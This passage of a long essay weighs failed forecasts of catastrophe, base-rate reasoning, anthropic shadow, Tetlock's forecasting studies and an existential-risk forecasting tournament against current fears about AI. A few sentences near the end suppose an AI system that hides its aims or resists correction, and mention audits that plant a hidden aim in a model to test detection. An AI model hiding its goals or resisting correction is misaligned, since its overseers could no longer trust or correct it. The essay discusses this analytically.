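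Bostrom may have overstated how much coordination it would take to limit the number of copies. Copies need chips, only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Limiting computing power could therefore be much easier than limiting births, which India and China attempted with ugly results. Governments phased out ozone-destroying gases, but those had cheap replacements, whereas a country that gave up artificial workers would give up most of its growth.

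### Wages so far

Human wages have not collapsed, and the data on AI's effects are still thin. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked payroll records to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including programming, accounting and journalism. By the end of 2024 most of these workers had used chatbots, but the average effect on their earnings and hours was indistinguishable from zero, and the data ruled out changes of more than about 1%.

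In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found a clearer sign of trouble in American payroll records. Since late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady, and pay hardly moved. Companies seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than cut wages. Other causes, such as higher interest rates and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, may explain part of the fall.

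*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, considers several possible paths to 2030. In the most extreme, the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, while wages are 11.5% lower in office and professional jobs and higher elsewhere. The lower wages are still far above subsistence, and the scenario resembles the stage at which people move into work that machines can't yet do.

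None of this tests the copying argument, which concerns a world where machines can do practically every job. Both Barnett and his critics would expect steady wages today, and rising wages would be compatible with either view. A more informative test would be to watch a single occupation that AI can fully take over, and see whether the pay of the people still in it falls towards the cost of running the software. If their pay stayed well above that cost for years while chips were plentiful, that would count against the argument.

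## What failed forecasts of doom show about new ones

It is too early to judge Barnett's forecast that human wages may fall below subsistence by 2045. Many older warnings can already be checked, and the table lists the main ones that gave dates.

| Forecast | Horizon | What happened | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jevons, 1865: dear coal ends Britain's growth | 1965 at the latest | Coal output peaked in 1913, but income per head tripled in the century to 1961 | Nothing can replace coal |
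| Hubbert, 1956: American oil peaks, then declines | 1965 to 1970 | Output peaked in 1970 and passed that record in 2018 | Drilling methods stay the same |
| Von Foerster, 1960: population heads for infinity | November 2026 | About 8.3 billion people | The growth rate keeps rising |
| Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions starve | 1970s, later also the 1980s | Famines killed about 5 million | Harvests cannot rise in time |
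| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972: growth stops, probably in a collapse | 2072 | Still open | None so far |
| Ehrlich, 1980: five metals become dearer | 1990 | All five became cheaper after inflation, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07 | Demand outruns supply |
| Ehrlich and Schneider, 1995: 15 trends get worse | About 2004 | 11 of the 15 did | None, for those 11 |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998: world oil peaks | About 2008 | Conventional oil levelled off, but total supply kept rising | Other sources stay marginal |
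| Simmons, 2005: oil averages $200 | 2010 | About $71 in 2005 dollars | Demand holds up |
| Epoch AI, 2022: high-quality text runs out | About 2024 | It did not | The stock is small |
| Nebel and colleagues, 2023: industry collapses | 2024 to 2030 | Output grew in 2024 and 2025 | Industry peaks by about 2024 |
| Barnett, 2025: one chance in three that wages fall below subsistence | 2045 | Still open | None so far |

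None of the predicted disasters whose deadlines have passed happened. The forecasters did much better on physical quantities. Coal and American oil peaked roughly when Jevons and Hubbert expected, and world population grew almost as fast as Ehrlich thought it would. Ehrlich and Schneider were mostly right about trends such as carbon dioxide and cropland.

Failed forecasts usually went wrong in inferring the harm from the quantity. The harm depended on what people would do, and the forecasters assumed they would carry on as before. Easterbrook calls this the "Fallacy of the Uninterrupted Trend". He also finds it in Elon Musk's warnings about falling birth rates, so it isn't limited to people who fear growth.

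### The case for discounting the next warning

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) uses this record to argue against fears about AI. It compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI is that everyone on Earth dies. It opens with Ehrlich's line about the end coming within 15 years, which a reader could easily take for Yudkowsky's. It argues that evolution has made humans quick to see doom, and that both men had too much at stake to admit a mistake. It adds that acting on a false alarm does harm, since India sterilised people by force, and slowing down AI would mean that patients die whom new drugs could have saved.

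Comparing forecasts of AI doom to Ehrlich's provides weak evidence about AI, because two people can sound alike when one is right and the other is wrong. The comparison also overstates Ehrlich's role in the policies of India and China, which his book did little to cause. Its better part is a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world must go without ending before a forecaster concludes that his reason for predicting the end was wrong.

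Brand's question has an answer if the forecaster gives a probability and a deadline. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years at 99% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. If 20 years pass without one, the odds favouring the sceptic's view over the other person's become 99 times what they were at the start. If the first person had said 50%, the odds would only roughly double. Ehrlich wrote in 1968 as if he were certain, so his forecast lost much of its credibility when the catastrophe didn't happen in the 1970s. Barnett's estimate of one in three would lose little credibility after 20 years without a catastrophe.

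Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to score because he avoids dates. Pessimists Archive quotes him as saying that children conceived in 2022 have "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten", which they will start in about 2027 or 2028. But a fair chance of living is not a forecast that they will die, and Pessimists Archive puts the word "only" before the phrase, outside the quotation marks.

Ben Landau-Taylor makes a stronger version of the argument in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), because he explains why false alarms keep appearing. In his account, intellectuals first argue, usually soundly, that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then write vivid scenarios in which it happens within a decade or two, based on much looser assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists spread these scenarios without the caveats. The public waits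 for twenty or thirty years, then loses interest without anyone having settled the argument. He traces the pattern from fear of industrial war after 1918 through radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution and global warming to AI.

If Landau-Taylor is right, widespread fear of a catastrophe is poor evidence that it is coming, since people would fear something anyway. This is a good reason to ignore how popular a fear is, but not to ignore the argument for it. He says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

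Some of the failures on Landau-Taylor's list are also debatable. In 1932 the former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. War came seven years later and killed about 7% of Europeans. Landau-Taylor counts this as a failed prophecy because civilisation survived, but as a warning of mass death it came true. The fear of nuclear war hasn't been tested, because it concerns what would happen if there were a war, and there hasn't been one.

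### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered arguments of this kind in "Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument" (2024), a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone had argued that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. Alexander thought this was no better than arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

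Alexander tried to find a sensible principle behind the argument. One possibility is that most technologies turn out fine, but people make the same argument about overpopulation, which is not a technology. Another is that the world never ends, but forecasters of overpopulation did not say that everyone would die, and some warnings of mass death have come true, such as those about the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. The coffee story might instead be meant to remind people of many other false alarms. Alexander says one would then have to show that false alarms outnumber the dangers people ignored, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. He says nobody has done that count.

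He also admits that his own side does the same thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows only that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which was already well known.

Alexander is right about single examples, especially ones that someone went looking for. His argument is weaker against a fairly chosen list, because he concedes that one randomly chosen case would be slight evidence, and twenty would be stronger evidence. His examples of successful warnings are also weak. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten described an acquaintance who would object that nobody predicted those mass deaths early enough to count. That seems correct for the Black Death and for AIDS, which doctors recognised only after it had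 begun to spread, but it is wrong for the Second World War, as Baldwin's speech shows.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of cases

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating a chance from a short record. If something has happened s times in n cases, the chance that it happens next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, one thinks every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A rate of p produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so each failure shifts belief towards low rates. The average of p after n failures is

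∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 2)

Suppose a critic collects 20 forecasts of catastrophe whose deadlines have passed, and none came true. Under the rule of succession, the chance that the next one is right is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. The 20 is illustrative, since the table above contains only a handful of forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

The result depends on which past cases belong in the reference class.

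| Cases counted | Number | Came true | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts of collapse or mass death | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| The same forecasts, treated as five separate arguments | 5 | 0 | 14% |
| The 20, plus warnings of a second world war and of a global pandemic | 22 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Ehrlich and Schneider's list of trends | 15 | 11 | 71% |
| Centuries in which humanity might have died out | 2,000 | 0 | 0.05% |

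The second row matters because the critic's 20 cases are not independent. If a dozen writers forecast famine for the same reason and the same new wheat proves them all wrong, their forecasts count as one mistake rather than twelve. The pandemic in the third row is covid. Virologists had warned of something like it for decades but gave no date. The last row uses the roughly 200,000 years that our species has existed. That record is reassuring about volcanoes and asteroids, but not about dangers that nobody could have created before the twentieth century.

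The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule gives the first forecast of doom an even chance of being right, which is far too generous. A common alternative adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, instead of one of each, and gives 2.4% after 20 failures. A defender of the AI argument might reply that no earlier case involved building something more capable than its builders. If that rules out all the earlier cases, Laplace's rule gives 50%, which reflects only ignorance and is no reason to worry or relax.

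Past failures probably justify giving a forecast of catastrophe a 2% to 15% chance of being right before considering anything else about it. That is low, but most people would want to know more about a 5% chance of disaster.

The next step is to read the argument. Suppose independent specialists check the forecast, and their check passes 80% of correct forecasts and 10% of false ones (both figures are invented). A forecast's 4.5% chance of being correct then rises to about 28% if it passes and drops to about 1% if it fails. The reader learns far more from the check than from the 20 old cases.

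Checks of this kind would have cast doubt on several of the forecasts in the table. In the summer of 1968, anyone who looked up India's wheat harvest could have seen that it had just beaten the previous record by more than a third. By the 1970s the world's population growth rate was falling, although the doomsday equation required it to rise. In 2005 oil futures prices did not support a forecast of $200. But specialists can also be wrong, and many informed people thought Ehrlich was right. If false forecasts passed the check half the time, a pass would raise the 4.5% only to about 7%.

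### When nobody would be left to notice

If a forecast of extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it, so the list of past forecasts could only contain failures. Cold Button Issues' *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this argument to excuse the forecasters' record and concludes that "doomsday preachers may be great at their job."

The idea comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, who argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing. In their example, a catastrophe such as a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among the histories that still have people in them at the end of a period, an eruption occurred in only

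(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

Survivors would tend to find one eruption in every eleven periods when the true rate is one in two. If they relied on that record, they would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this calculation in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) but says it answers the wrong question. The survivors want to know how high the rate is, given what they have found. To work that out, they must also count their own survival as evidence, since it would be very unlikely if the rate were high.

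Suppose that people look back over eleven periods and find exactly one eruption. Their chance of surviving all eleven is 0.14% if the true rate is one eruption in two periods and 39% if it is one in eleven, so their survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, which is the effect Ćirković and his colleagues describe. Dividing 280 by four leaves odds of about 70 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, so the survivors should believe their record.

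Thomas compares this to a man who flips a coin many times to find out whether it is fair. His dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. If the dog doesn't bark, the man has no reason to change his estimate, because he has already counted the heads. Similarly, once we have counted past eruptions, our survival is no further evidence of how often they happen.

Thomas seems to be right, at least in the simple case. Toby Crisford had already reached a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, adding that some shadow might remain if there are many inhabited planets and one makes special assumptions about which observers to compare oneself with. The researcher Lukas Finnveden, commenting on a post about Thomas's paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), found only a small effect in a two-planet example and thought it depended on unreasonable assumptions.

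If 20 preachers of doom had each had an independent, even chance of being right, the chance that anyone would still be here would be about one in a million. Our survival is strong evidence that they were poor forecasters.

In any case, the excuse could cover very few of the forecasts in the table. A famine that killed a tenth of humanity would leave survivors to record it, and anyone can check the price of copper. Ehrlich was wrong about the 1970s, but if he had been right, people would have been alive to report it.

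### Warnings that prevented the harm

A self-defeating forecast is a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it. Such warnings make the record of doom forecasts look worse than it is, since people remember them as false alarms. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that people who deny climate change cite the ozone layer and the millennium bug as false alarms. A forecaster who says a warning was self-defeating has to show that people acted because of it, and that the harm would have happened otherwise.

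The forecast of ozone loss passes both tests. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, two years before governments agreed to phase out the gases. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without that agreement, in which two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. The date is doubtful because the simulation assumed that production would grow by 3% a year, the sort of assumption that misled Jevons, but the chemistry is sound and the hole had already been observed.

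The millennium bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored the year as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The repairs certainly fixed real faults, but Italy, which prepared much less than Britain or the United States, also had few problems. One reader of Astral Codex Ten recalled that about half of small businesses had done nothing, and that he had expected this to do real damage. Another suggested that suppliers had corrected the software those firms used. That would partly explain the lack of damage, but the warnings of planes falling from the sky and cities without power would probably have been wrong even with far fewer repairs.

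If the ozone warning counts as correct and is added to the critic's 20 cases, the base rate given by Laplace's rule rises from 4.5% to 2 in 23, or about 9%.

The defense that a forecast failed because people heeded it is much weaker for the forecasts in the table. India and Pakistan had ordered their wheat seed before *The Population Bomb* came out, and couples had fewer children without von Foerster's taxes. William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, cited the coal question in 1866 when he argued for paying off the national debt, which did nothing to increase the supply of coal. For coal, oil and metals, people mainly responded to prices, as they would have without any forecast, and a forecast that leaves out that response is mistaken.

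### How other long-range forecasts did

Forecasts of doom are a small part of all long-range forecasts. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky looked at predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, so he would not be selecting people for having made accurate predictions. He commissioned Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, to go through about a third of their non-fiction and mark every prediction it could find as right, wrong or unclear. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. The final column gives a harsher score, which counts every unclear case as a miss.

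| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring unclear cases | Share right, counting them as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. He wrongly predicted that a good deal of traffic would float a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein did far worse, getting only one right of the 17 predictions that Arb considered difficult and could score.

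Karnofsky concluded that the record was fine, and that people who spend thousands of hours on forecasts about AI should do better than novelists guessing off the cuff. He had already argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, so the result suited him. He admits that his verdict also depends on how hard the predictions were, and some were hard to get wrong. For example, Arb marked as right a statement that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full.

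The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasting record looks very different depending on how strictly it is scored. In 1999 he made a long list of predictions for 2009 and 2019. According to Karnofsky, volunteers marked about as many of the 2009 predictions true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. Peter Diamandis, an admirer, has put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, but only 4 of the 59 scorable predictions on the list Diamandis relied on came true as written. Kurzweil expected progress in computing to drive almost everything else forward at the same speed, an optimistic form of the assumption that a trend will continue uninterrupted.

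Karnofsky also reports a study of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, that judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener seem to have been 90 to 95% sure of their forecasts. As Karnofsky notes, a forecaster who is right 45% of the time on hard questions knows something, even if the claim to be right 95% of the time is absurd. Ehrlich was also overconfident, but he got the direction of the trend in famine wrong as well.

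*Futurism's Track Record* describes a pattern that fits both groups of forecasters. Futurists have been fairly good at predicting what would become technically possible, but their dates have been too early and they have been poor at foreseeing the social consequences. A forecast of catastrophe from AI has to be right about what machines will be able to do, roughly when, and what will happen to people as a result. If each part had a 45% chance of being right and the parts were independent, all three would be right about 9% of the time. The parts probably aren't independent, and a warning without a date needs only two of them, which would both be right about 20% of the time under the same assumptions.

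### How fears about AI differ from fears of scarcity

Shortages usually develop slowly, and prices rise early enough for people to respond. Copper, for example, becomes more expensive years before anyone runs out of it. When a new wheat variety solves a food shortage, the shortage does not adapt in response. Yudkowsky and others fear an AI system that pursues its own goals and plans better than people do. Such a system might hide its aims or resist correction. If so, the argument that people adapt is weaker than it was against Ehrlich, because the system can adapt too.

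The AI argument also differs from forecasts of shortage because the outcomes it describes, human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, rule out recovery. A population can grow back after a famine if some people survive, so anyone who forecasts existential catastrophe from shortage also has to show that people couldn't recover.

Julian Simon saw human ingenuity as the answer to scarcity, but with AI, ingenuity creates the danger. It could also supply the remedy, since researchers can use AI systems to study and restrain other AI systems. The remedy would have to arrive in time. Ehrlich faced much the same question with wheat, and he wrongly assumed that the remedy would come too late.

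Forecasters tend to extrapolate the growth of a danger but assume that the work against it stays constant, because that work is harder to extrapolate. This is the most important similarity between the failed forecasts and the new ones. Landau-Taylor's complaint in Palladium about an unjustified leap from "possible in principle" to "soon" also applies, since the argument that a superhuman AI could kill everyone doesn't show when anyone will build one. His own view that the technology of 2026 is not especially close to destroying civilisation needs support just as much, and he gives little.

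Both kinds of forecast also depend on a limit that nobody has measured. For Ehrlich it was the carrying capacity, and for AI it is the level at which extra intelligence stops bringing much extra power. Pessimists Archive accuses Yudkowsky of assuming no diminishing returns. It also fairly objects to his favourite comparison, chess, because chess has fixed rules and lets a computer practise millions of times. A reader replied under the article that diminishing returns surely set in somewhere, and that what matters is whether they do so before AI becomes dangerous.

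In 2023 Yudkowsky wanted governments to track sales of the chips used to train AI and to be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. A more moderate open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. An unnecessary pause would delay some benefits, perhaps including drugs that would have saved lives, but an airstrike could start a war. Like forced sterilisation in India, airstrikes therefore need much stronger evidence beforehand than a pause does.

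In 1968, the doubtful step in Ehrlich's argument was the assumption that harvests could not rise quickly, and farmers in the Punjab were already testing it. The equivalent question for AI is whether developers can detect and correct a system whose aims differ from the ones they intended. Researchers can test part of this by planting a hidden aim in an existing model and seeing whether a separate team finds it. Success would not prove that the method works on a much more capable model, which might be better at hiding its aims. Repeated failure on today's models would be a reason for concern that doesn't depend on any trend continuing.

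## Why economists, ecologists and forecasters disagree

Ehrlich's critics and defenders agree that the famines he forecast did not come, and Hubbert's critics and defenders agree that American oil output passed its old record, but in both cases the two sides draw opposite lessons. Some of the disagreement is about measurable things, such as how quickly engineers find a substitute for an expensive fuel. The rest is about how far to trust the past when a danger is new, which is much harder to settle.

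### Four readings of the same record

Ecologists have seen many populations that looked healthy until shortly before they crashed. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. The herd grew to about 1,350 by 1957 and 6,000 by 1963, while eating the lichen it needed in winter, which takes decades to grow back. Three years later 42 animals were left. Ecologists fear the same for humans, because eight billion people use groundwater, soil and fish faster than nature restores them. On this view, rising life expectancy is to be expected in the first half of an overshoot. Extinct species don't come back, and a warmer atmosphere takes centuries to cool, so they argue that a society that waits for proof will act too late to prevent the damage.

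Economists point out that reindeer, unlike people, could not plant lichen, ration it or pay others to find another food. Forecasts of scarcity have been too pessimistic for two centuries, which suggests that they kept leaving out the same factor, and economists say that factor is substitution. Forecasters cannot list the substitutes in advance, and many conclude that there won't be any. Economists generally doubt that markets protect what nobody owns, so they want governments to tax or ration pollution, and expect people to respond by finding cleaner substitutes.

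Trained forecasters are wary of both the economists' and the ecologists' accounts. They start from how often similar events have happened and move away from that base rate only as far as the evidence requires. Persuasive accounts of dramatic change are more common than dramatic change itself. Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing, even though each detail makes it less likely. Forecasters have also tracked the accuracy of their predictions, which gives them some standing to criticize the other two groups.

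Researchers on existential risk answer that the forecasting scores can't include an extinction. People learned to prevent famine and smog by living through them, which isn't possible with extinction. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity first became able to destroy itself with nuclear weapons, so its long survival before 1945 is little evidence about the dangers since. He counts everyone who might ever live among the losses, so he thinks even a small chance of ruin justifies a great deal of effort to prevent it. He estimates that the world spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its technologies don't destroy it.

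### Whether knowledge outruns depletion

According to Reason's *Resource Bet Redux*, the ecologist Kenneth Watt told an audience at Swarthmore College in 1970 that crude oil would run out by 2000 if trends continued. He treated oil as a fixed stock, whereas Simon thought the cost of extraction mattered more. The useful question is whether knowledge lowers that cost faster than depletion raises it.

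The economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse tested this in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963). They measured how much labour and machinery American producers needed for each unit of output between 1870 and 1957. For farming, mining, fishing and forestry together, the amount fell by more than half. For minerals it fell by more than three quarters, although miners were digging poorer ore. For timber it rose by about half. Miners had saved labour partly by burning more fuel, so a modern version should count energy as well. If the labour, machinery and energy needed for a tonne of copper rose steadily for a few decades, Simon's followers would struggle to defend their view.

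If a resource really does shrink, what matters is how easily something else can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When energy becomes 1% dearer relative to other inputs, businesses use σ% less of it relative to them. If s is energy's share of total costs and p is its relative price, then

s / (1 − s) = constant × p^(1 − σ)

Suppose energy is 5% of costs and its price rises tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, as Nordhaus assumed when he criticised World3, energy's share of costs stays at 5%. If σ is 0.5, the share rises to 14%, and if σ is 0.2, to 25%. When σ is below 1 and the price keeps rising, the share approaches 100%, and the scarce input eventually limits total output unless technology reduces the need for it.

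John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson estimated σ for American energy use in a 2021 paper and found that it was close to zero from one year to the next. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, however, energy-saving technology began to improve much faster, while technology that saves labour and capital improved more slowly. This supports the ecologists about the short run and the economists about the long run. The shift also has a drawback that Simon tended to leave out, since engineers working to save fuel are not making progress on something else. The oil lost in the Hormuz crisis of 2026 should provide another test. If the estimate still holds, energy's share of costs will jump and then take several years to fall.

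### What prices leave out

Ecologists have the better evidence on whether prices cover what matters. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), an article by the journalist David Epstein, grants that Simon was right about food and energy but notes that cleaner air and water owed much to regulation. For example, Scott Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, shows how far mercury in Great Lakes fish has fallen, and Alexander writes that he knows of nobody who credits anything but stricter environmental laws. In *Betting the Future of the Planet*, a chapter of his book on the Simon–Ehrlich wager, the historian Paul Sabin writes that each man made contributions the other would not acknowledge. He thinks nations would never have agreed to protect the ozone layer if scientists had not raised the alarm.

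Events after governments acted look more like the economists' account. For decades, power companies in the United States had been free to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and had little reason to stop. In 1990 the government capped these emissions and let companies trade permits for them. Once they had to hold permits, many companies switched to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, and by 2010 their emissions had fallen by about two thirds, at far less cost than the industry had warned.

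So the disagreement about pollution is mostly about whether governments will put a price on it, which is a political question. They have made a weak start with carbon dioxide. Roughly a quarter of the world's emissions now carry a price, usually far below the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 damage estimate of $190 a ton. Economists have less to offer on the loss of wild species. They can put a price on bees' pollination of an orchard, but nobody has a credible price for an unstudied species of beetle.

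### Tetlock's scores

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years checking whether experts' forecasts came true, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* traces the idea to 1984, when he was the youngest member of a committee on American–Soviet relations. Collins explains in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that an expert would divide ten points among three possible outcomes, for instance that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock then scored the forecasts on calibration (whether things an expert called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether the expert gave higher odds to things that happened than to things that didn't).

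Tetlock's study covered 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007). The experts were overconfident. When they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. Simple statistical rules beat the experts, but Tetlock rejects the claim, often reported in newspapers, that they did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

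He also sorted the experts by outlook. One of his scales ran from "doomsters", some of whom thought the world was running out of everything, to "boomsters", who thought people could find a cheap substitute for everything. The two groups roughly match Ehrlich's side and Simon's. Neither group did better than the other. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, reports that experts near the middle of the scale did better than those at either end. Extreme pessimists exaggerated the chance of change for the worse, and extreme optimists the chance of change for the better.

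How experts thought predicted how accurate they were. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many little things. Foxes forecast better. After a wrong forecast, they shifted their views by 59% of the amount that the rules of probability required, while hedgehogs shifted theirs by 19%. If an expert's confidence in a theory should have dropped from 80% to 40%, a typical fox's would have dropped to about 56% and a typical hedgehog's to about 72%.

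Hedgehogs often said they had been wrong only about the date, a defence Ehrlich also used. Epstein's article describes both Ehrlich and Simon as growing more dogmatic over the years. Both were hedgehogs, and Simon, who won their bet, was not obviously the better forecaster.

Tetlock's scores can't show who was right about resources, because his questions mostly concerned elections, wars and economic growth over one to five years, whereas the effects of a carrying capacity might take a century to appear. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), also from Tetlock's research, makes the more general point that a theorist's forecasting record is weak evidence of whether the theory is true. Ehrlich's failed famine predictions are a strong reason to distrust the next date he gives, but much weaker evidence about whether groundwater is running out.

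Longer forecasts can still have some value, however. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) checked answers that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 to questions about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move. By the paper's own account, the samples were small and the participants were rushed. Few other tests of this length exist, partly because many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy found when it looked for them.

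### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to get forecasters and specialists to agree about the worst outcomes. It had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. The largest group of experts worked on AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the results the following year.

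The tournament had 172 questions and four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes prizes for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

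The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, alongside Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. Ord's estimates ought to be somewhat higher because they cover roughly a century from 2020 and the wider category of existential catastrophe.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Engineered germs | 0.01% | 1% | about 3% |
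| Nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | about 17% |

The two groups were closer on global catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of one by 2100 at about 9%, and experts put it at 20%. They therefore disagreed most about whether such a catastrophe would kill everyone.

Ord puts the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 and the risk from all other environmental damage, including overpopulation, resource exhaustion and species loss, at another 1 in 1,000. He thinks the risk from AI is a hundred times larger than either. Critics who treat existential-risk researchers as Ehrlich's heirs miss that Ord is closer to Simon than to Ehrlich on whether running out of resources will end civilisation.

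### Why nobody changed their mind

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a tournament whose organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would produce an agreed set of odds. After months of argument, the groups remained about as far apart as when they started.

Part of the explanation is that the participants had little to lose from a bad forecast, since nobody will be paid in 2100 for having been right about extinction. The organisers tried to get round this by rewarding people for predicting what the other participants would say, which encourages careful listening but doesn't penalise anyone for being wrong about the world. The participants also came from groups with opposite habits. People who choose to study a danger tend to think it serious, while superforecasters had earned their title on questions where the dramatic answer is usually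 wrong.

Experts and superforecasters can also respond reasonably to the same argument and still disagree. If an argument doubled the odds of extinction from AI for everyone who heard it, a superforecaster would go from 0.38% to 0.76% and an expert from 3% to almost 6%, which is still about eight times the superforecaster's figure. To close the gap, they would need evidence that one side expected and the other did not. There was hardly any, because the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to 45 questions about the nearer future.

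Waiting won't do much to settle the disagreement either. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, 1% by 2100 is about 0.013% a year and 6% is about 0.08%. Ten years without an extinction would shift the odds between these two views by less than 1%. Stewart Brand asked how many quiet years it takes before a prophet of doom should reconsider. For one who says 6%, ten such years would be little reason to do so.

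A smaller follow-up brought together 22 people who were either worried about AI (with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100) or sceptical (0.12%). It asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. Neither group changed its views much. But when the organisers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance at about 30% and the worried group at about 40%. A good deal of the disagreement was therefore about timing, since the sceptics also thought AI could do harm, but more slowly.

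### Scoring the short-range questions

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, and that both had done far better than educated members of the public. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

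The forecasters' predictions about AI were the least accurate. Four questions were about when AI systems would reach certain scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, or win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. On average, the superforecasters had given what happened a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

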